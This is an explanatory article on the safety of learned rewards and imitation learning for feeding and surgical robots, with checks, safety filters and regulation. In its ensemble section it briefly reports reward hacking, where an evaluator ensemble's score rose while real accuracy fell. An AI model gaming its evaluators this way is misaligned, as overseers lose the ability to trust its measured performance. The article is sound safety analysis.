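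Computing the posterior takes a lot of computation when the reward is a large neural network, so engineers usually train several networks and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes this as the most common uncertainty-based way to choose questions. But networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong reward.

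The main experiments on this come from language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, pairing each of five random seeds for pretraining with each of five for fine-tuning. The models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but two with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 summaries. Combining several models reduced the harm from optimising a flawed reward, especially when their pretraining differed, but it didn't remove errors that all of them shared, such as a preference for long-winded summaries.

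Later work found the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the score from a group of evaluators kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that an ensemble averages out independent errors but keeps shared ones, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement among evaluators can't reveal an error they all share.

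The two boxes show how this can happen. If ten simple learners all start with weights of zero, they end with weights in the ratio 1 to 2 and all pick the small red box, although the posterior gives the other box a 20% chance. Different random starting weights would preserve some disagreement, because training never changes the part of the weights that these demonstrations leave undetermined. Neural networks may also share a bias that random starting weights don't remove. If they all detect colour more easily than size, they could still agree on the wrong box.

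## What this means for robots that assist and treat people

A mistake like picking the wrong box, which only wastes time, can injure a patient when the robot is holding a hot spoon or a cutting tool. What a medical robot has learned determines which of the earlier failures apply to it. The feeding and surgical robots reported in 2026 mostly copy movements, follow explicit instructions or leave control to a person. Learned rewards appear mainly in experiments and in analyses of past treatment.

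### Feeding robots in 2026

A few feeding robots have been used outside the laboratory. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes one that has worked in homes, offices and cafeterias, and another, FEAST, that two community researchers used at home for five days. To adapt FEAST, a user speaks or types an instruction, and the language model GPT-4o turns it into an edit to the robot's decision rules.

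In *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives*, Wong, Thamrongaphichartkul and colleagues (2026) built a robot that learns from a single demonstration and infers no reward. One person scooped food and moved the spoon to a mouth while cameras tracked the spoon. The robot reproduces this movement, setting the start from the tray's position and the end from the mouth's position. It measures both positions only once, before it moves, so if the patient then turns away, the spoon still goes to where the mouth was.

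Because the engineers give the robot the position of the mouth as its goal, no learned reward can send the spoon behind the head. But copying has failures of its own. In the formula that Wong and colleagues use, a spring pulls the spoon towards the goal, and an added force reproduces the shape of the demonstrated path. If the fit is exact and the timing stays the same, the movement in each direction becomes

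$$y(t) - y_0 = \frac{g - y_0}{g^{d} - y^{d}_0}\,\big(y^{d}(t) - y^{d}_0\big),$$

where $y_0$ is the start, $g$ is the goal and $d$ marks the demonstration. Suppose the demonstrated spoon swings 6 cm to the left on its way and ends 1 cm to the left of where it started. For a patient whose mouth is 4 cm to the left, the formula makes the swing 24 cm. For one whose mouth is 1 cm to the right, the spoon swings 6 cm to the right, perhaps into something that the demonstrator was avoiding.

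*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) infers how fast people with paralysis want a robot to move, how often they want it to notify them and how far away they want it to stay. The study left out feeding and physical handovers, and a person operated the robot's arm remotely. Care providers may one day teach such robots. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) studied what hinders care providers when they teach a robot over several visits to a home without live feedback from a robotics expert.

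### Surgical robots in 2026

Surgeons still control robot-assisted operations in hospitals, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). Surgeons remotely steered even the humanoid robots that made news in July for operating "without doctors present," according to *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026).

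Research robots do more on their own, and the most advanced ones learn by copying human demonstrations. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to grab, pull and release the thread at every stitch to assist with suturing. The arm learned from 160 demonstrations that people gave by steering it. In a live trial with a surgeon, the best policy completed 92% of the stitches.

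In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a robot remove the appendix from live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits. A network trained on these demonstrations produced the next 1.6 seconds of movement from the camera image and the instruments' positions. On four new rabbits, the surgeon placed the instruments, told the robot which phase of the operation it was in, and could take over at any moment. The robot completed three of the four operations, including the cut, which it made with an electric current. In the fourth, the arm stopped at a joint limit before the learned policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

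### A learned reward for electrocautery

Surgeons use electrocautery to cut tissue with heat from an electric current. In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) taught a robot one part of this task, finding the point where a flap of tissue is still attached and cutting it there. Their robot learned a reward, unlike the robots above.

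They began in a simulator with 60 scenes, each with the attachment in a different place, and 30 trajectories per scene. No surgeon gave these demonstrations. A deliberately poor motion planner sent the tool to random places and sometimes to the attachment. A program then ranked pairs of trajectories from the same scene, using a true reward that the learner never saw:

$$R = \max_{b} \frac{1}{\lVert e - b\rVert^{2} + \epsilon}.$$

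Here $e$ is the position of the tool's tip, $b$ is an attachment point and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the reward finite.

A depth camera gave the learner a cloud of 256 points representing the tissue. A network trained to compress and reconstruct 10,000 such clouds turned each one into 256 numbers. The reward network took these numbers and the tool's position as input, and learned from the rankings with the Bradley-Terry model. Reinforcement learning then trained a policy on the learned reward, using 450 simulated robots in parallel.

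The resulting policy reached the attachment in 80% of simulated runs, while a policy trained on the true reward reached it in almost 90%. The learned-reward policy did 45% better than a clone trained on the same number of expert demonstrations. This comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because its policy was also trained in the simulator and the clone was not. In a simpler task with two spheres to touch, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded almost 80% of the time.

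Karimi and colleagues also measured how often the reward ranked new pairs correctly when they trained it on fewer comparisons.

| Comparisons used | Two spheres: pairs ranked correctly | Cutting: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 13,050 | 86.7% | 76.9% |
| 6,525 | 86.6% | 77.9% |
| 3,262 | 85.9% | 79.4% |
| 1,631 | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| 815 | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| 407 | 72.1% | 79.4% |

They report that the cutting task needed 815 comparisons to reach 80% success. Apparently 407 were too few, even though the reward learned from them was at least as accurate as any other. Tien and colleagues also found that a reward's accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the policy.

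The physical test used the reward, compression network and policy from the simulator on a real arm, without retraining them. The arm worked on two pieces of beef muscle joined at a single point. From one depth image, the policy generated 200 possible movements, and the robot carried out the one with the highest learned reward, without taking another image along the way. Once the tool had settled, the arm cut with a scripted side-to-side motion.

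The robot succeeded in five of seven trials, each with the attachment in a different place. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 29% to 96%. In both failures, the tool stopped just short of the attachment. The camera had produced point clouds unlike those in training, and the network had rebuilt them poorly, probably because real tissue looks different from simulated tissue.

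The trials therefore tested new attachment points and the move from simulated to real tissue. Karimi and colleagues report no tests with different lighting or another type of tissue, and the tissue was not alive. The true reward also depends only on the distance to the attachment, so even a perfect copy of it would not penalize the robot for burning whatever is next to the attachment.

Before it moves, a robot can check for a poor reconstruction by comparing the rebuilt point cloud with the original. If the match is poor, it could defer to a surgeon instead of cutting.

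### A learned reward for intensive care

Researchers have applied IRL to sepsis treatment, low blood pressure in intensive care, and decisions about ventilation and sedation. Benac and colleagues describe these uses as retrospective. The researchers infer what clinicians seemed to be aiming for in past cases, rather than advising on the next patient.

Their own study of low blood pressure shows how such a reward is learned and checked. Hospital records don't let a program try out treatments, so Benac and colleagues fit the reward $r$ and the long-run value $Q$ of each treatment together, so that for every recorded step

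$$Q(x,a) \approx r(x,a) + \gamma V(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the patient's next recorded condition and $V$ is its value. The records contain only treatments that clinicians gave, so the values of the other treatments rest on much weaker evidence.

The main check was how often the resulting policy chose the same treatment as the clinicians. This measures how well the reward describes the clinicians, but it doesn't show that patients would do well if a program optimised the reward.

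It is difficult to check from records how well the policy would work. If it recommends a drug and the clinician gave fluids, nobody knows what the drug would have done. When given all the recorded variables, the policy agreed with the clinicians on 63.2% of decisions. If each agreement is independent of the others, the policy would agree on ten decisions in a row in about 1% of stays, or about 17 of the 1,684 in the data. Statistical methods can extract some information from partial agreement, but unrecorded variables, such as a missing blood pressure reading, can bias the results. Benac and colleagues suggest using the amount of missing information to decide whether to trust such an evaluation.

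### Why medical demonstrations leave so much open

Medical demonstrations are few and less varied than their number suggests. The 849 demonstrations from Yee and colleagues last 135 minutes in total and come from four rabbits in a single session. Many are rehearsals on the same animal, so they contain far more information about how the surgeon moves than about how rabbits differ.

Demonstrations of dangerous moments are even rarer. The surgeon rehearsed each cut without current and switched the current on only for the last attempt on each rabbit, so there are at most four demonstrations of a real cut. None of them shows what to do after a cut in the wrong place. Engineers can't ask a surgeon to injure patients to teach a robot how to recover, so these demonstrations are harder to collect than crashes in a simulated car.

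Experts also act on what they feel. The instruments' sensors recorded position, angle and jaw opening, but not the resistance of the tissue. If a surgeon stops pulling because the tissue feels about to tear, the recording shows only that the pull stopped. A similar image may appear in another demonstration where the surgeon kept pulling. Resistance is then a hidden confounder, and the robot can't learn when to stop from the images alone. Newer equipment may reduce this gap. Nordqvist reports that the da Vinci 5, a robot that surgeons steer from a console, received European clearance for force feedback in September. To use force, a learner would need both recordings of it and a robot that can sense it.

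### Swapping features that go together

The earlier failures suggest four checks for a learned reward or a copied policy. The easiest is to list the features that always appeared with the target in the demonstrations, then build scenes that contain the target without those features, or the features without the target.

In the electrocautery data, the attachment always lay within the same rectangle, about 3% of the tissue's area. A reward for staying near the middle of that rectangle would rank many trajectories correctly. The physical trials used a rectangle of the same size, so they couldn't rule out that the robot had learned such a reward. Moving the attachment to the other half of the tissue would test this. The engineer should look at how the reward ranks trajectories in the new scenes, and at the robot's first movement, before its own mistakes can affect its inputs.

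Yee and colleagues removed one such feature in advance. They withheld from the policy how far the surgical instrument's jaws were open, because it would learn that closed jaws should keep closing, just as a driving policy can learn to brake when the brake light is on. Wang and colleagues varied the background and the camera's position, and found that a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model performed best with new backgrounds.

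This check detects distractor features. It doesn't detect a reward that uses the right feature in the wrong way, such as one that keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the head, and it can't separate features that the sensors don't record. It also depends on someone thinking of the right pair to test, because twenty features form 190 pairs and few teams will test them all.

### Retraining after a change in dynamics

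For the next check, the engineer freezes the learned reward, changes the dynamics in a simulator and trains a new policy from scratch. The tissue might be stiffer, the tool heavier or the patient more likely to lean away. Running the old policy in the new conditions isn't enough, because a policy trained alongside a reward can work well even when a new policy trained on that reward would perform badly, as Gleave and colleagues found in their maze.

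Karimi and colleagues did part of this. They trained on a simulated da Vinci arm and tested on a different make of arm, so the robot's body changed. But their policy chose positions for the tool, and a separate controller computed the joint movements, so most of the difference between the arms didn't affect the policy. They also kept the old policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward could train a new one.

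Simulators make such tests possible but limit what the tests can show. Yee and colleagues gave the organs in their simulator a plausible softness but did not fit it to real specimens. An engineer could train on softer tissue and test on the stiffest, but a bleeding or scarred organ may behave in ways that no simulator setting reproduces.

The check catches potential-based shaping and rewards that are wrong in states that a new policy visits while it is still learning. It misses distractors, because a heavier tool doesn't change which objects appear together. It doesn't apply to robots that only copy demonstrations. They have no reward to retrain on, so an engineer can only run the same policy under the new dynamics and see where it fails.

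### Scoring behaviour without the learned reward

Both checks need a way to tell good behaviour from bad without using the learned reward. EPIC and similar distances can't provide this because they need the true reward, but a sensor or an observer can. For a feeding robot, the measures might be the force on the face, the amount of food spilled and whether the person got to eat.

The appendix experiments show how far such a measure can disagree with a test on recorded data. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator. Their measures included how closely each design predicted the surgeon's recorded movements and how often it pushed an instrument more than 10 mm away from its entry point in the abdomen, which would strain the wound. The designs in the table differ in the network that processes the camera image. "Approach completed" means that the robot lifted the appendix, reached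 the right place and closed its jaws there without exceeding the 10 mm limit.

| Image network | Prediction error | Runs with a violation | Approach completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.145 | 88% | 12% |
| DINOv3, no layers retrained | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| DINOv3, last layer retrained | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| DINOv3, last two | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| DINOv3, last three | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
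| DINOv3, last four | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

As more of DINOv3's layers were trained on the surgeon's demonstrations, predictions improved but behaviour became more dangerous. Choosing the design with the lowest prediction error would have meant violations in 69% of runs. Each figure comes from only 16 runs, so neighbouring rows may not differ, but the difference between 6% and 69% is far too large to be chance. These policies copy movements, so their prediction error corresponds to the test accuracy of a learned reward.

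Safety alone is also a poor measure, because a robot can avoid straining the wound by not moving. One large pretrained model had violations in only 12% of runs, but it never closed the jaws on the tissue. Yee and colleagues therefore chose the design that completed the approach most often without a violation. Before the live operations, they also set limits on how often the policy could wrongly switch on the current. On held-out recordings, it did so 1.9% of the time, against a limit of 5%.

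An independent measure detects reward misidentification, whatever the cause, except where the resulting harm is one it doesn't count. The simulator measured strain on the entry point but not heat damage, and Karimi and colleagues counted completed cuts. A surgeon who lists possible injuries before seeing the robot at work will probably include some that the engineers overlooked.

### Testing on patients unlike those in the data

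The last check is to test the policy on patients, and preferably hospitals, that were left out of training entirely, instead of on randomly chosen recordings. If attempts on the same rabbit appear in both the training and test data, a policy can score well by learning what that rabbit looks like.

Using new animals exposed a fault in a separate network that Yee and colleagues had trained to recognise the phase of the operation from video. With the endoscope used in the live operations, its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon had to supply the phase. In the simulator, using a phase network trained on the demonstration videos had cut the share of completed approaches from 81% to 25%. A change of camera could therefore have caused an otherwise working policy to fail.

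On the other hand, some differences from the demonstrations did not stop the policy from finishing. In two of the three operations it completed, two of the six measurements of the instruments' starting position were outside the demonstrated range.

This check can catch a change in a hidden variable, such as a hospital where low blood pressure is more common, but only if someone measures how patients fare. Measuring agreement with the doctors' most common choice would miss it. The check can also miss rare conditions. If one patient in ten has an unusual anatomy, a test on four patients has a 66% chance of including none of them, and it takes 29 patients to reduce that chance below 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures fewer than one patient in a thousand, a developer would need about 3,000 operations without an injury.

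Few developers will run 3,000 trial operations on patients, so some faults will get through all four checks.

### Limits that apply during use

Engineers therefore add a second layer that restricts what the robot can do, whatever it has learned. The simplest restriction limits force. Wong's feeding robot has a compliant controller, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected the spoon to its planned position. If the spring's stiffness were 200 newtons per metre, a face 5 cm closer than planned would feel a push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag. But the force grows with the error, and if a learned policy aimed 20 cm behind the mouth, the spoon would push with 40 newtons. A robot with a learned goal therefore also needs a fixed maximum force. It could stay below that maximum and still deliver food that is too hot.

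Yee and colleagues allowed the cutting current to flow only under five conditions. The policy's request had to be strong enough and come twice in a row, the jaws had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and the operator's switch had to allow it. The jaws were closed for all 10.8 seconds of cutting under the policy's control. These conditions don't depend on the camera recognising anything, so a new endoscope can't disable them. But meeting them doesn't show that the jaws have closed on the right tissue.

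A safety filter is more flexible. It uses a function $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and negative in dangerous ones, and changes any command that would break the rule

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha\,h(x) \ge 0.$$

Let $h$ be the distance in centimetres from the spoon to a boundary it must not cross, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. The spoon can approach at up to 5 cm per second when it is 5 cm away and up to 1 cm per second when it is 1 cm away, and it must stop at the boundary. This guarantee depends on an accurate measurement of $h$. If the patient has leaned forward 3 cm since the last camera image, the filter allows the spoon to cross the true boundary at up to 3 cm per second.

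Someone usually has to write $h$ by hand. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, learn it from successful and failed demonstrations, with robotic wheelchairs in mind. A user labels each run as a success or failure without marking where it went wrong. The program must keep $h$ positive everywhere a successful run has been. It also incurs a penalty wherever $h$ is not negative on a failed run. These exceptions therefore fall on the harmless early part of each failed run, and the negative region shrinks to the places that only failed runs reached.

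In a simulation with one round obstacle on a flat surface, the learned region matched the obstacle well, even though no run had passed through the obstacle. The function's estimates were less certain in a safe area that few successful runs had crossed. Prabhakar and Billard left formal guarantees and tests on a wheelchair to later work.

A learned safety function can fail under the same shifts as a learned reward. In this test, $h$ depended only on the robot's position, so if someone moved the obstacle, the danger zone would stay where it was. The function is a sum of bumps centred on particular places, and far from all of them it approaches a constant, regardless of what is there. If it was trained on the same recordings as the reward, it may also be wrong in the same places. A safety filter helps most when it uses different sensors or a hand-written rule.

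Monitors can detect failures without a definition of danger set in advance. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) detects them from inconsistencies in a policy's behaviour and from a lack of progress, and needs no examples of failure. This should help when a robot hesitates over an unfamiliar image. A robot that pursues the wrong goal may behave consistently, so only the progress check could detect the failure.

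Human takeover can handle the widest range of problems, but it takes time. The controller in the rabbit operations limited the instruments to 50 mm per second, so an instrument could move 25 mm before a surgeon who needs half a second to react could respond. Human control is not necessarily gentler, either. Under the policy's control, the instruments never moved more than 0.84 mm from their entry points, and every reading above the 5 mm safety limit that day came while a person was steering, though people may have steered during harder moments, such as positioning. With a feeding robot, the person in danger may be unable to push the spoon away or press a button. FEAST lets users define their own gestures for controlling the robot, which is one way to give them a usable stop signal.

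### What regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency is still working out what it expects of robots that act on their own. It issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*), and its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include guidance on AI and on surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). MedTech Dive had earlier reported that the agency would finalise guidance on AI-enabled software, including how makers should manage it over its lifetime, only if resources allowed.

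On December 2 and 3, the FDA held a public workshop on medical robots with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The workshop's purpose was to gather experience and ideas to help evaluate the robots' benefits and risks, according to the FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). Developers have draft guidance but no settled standard for testing a surgical robot that acts on its own. Industry and patient groups have asked the agency to address questions about animal testing and simulation in the draft, as RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports. The agency's answers will affect how much developers can rely on results like those from the simulated organs and the four rabbits.
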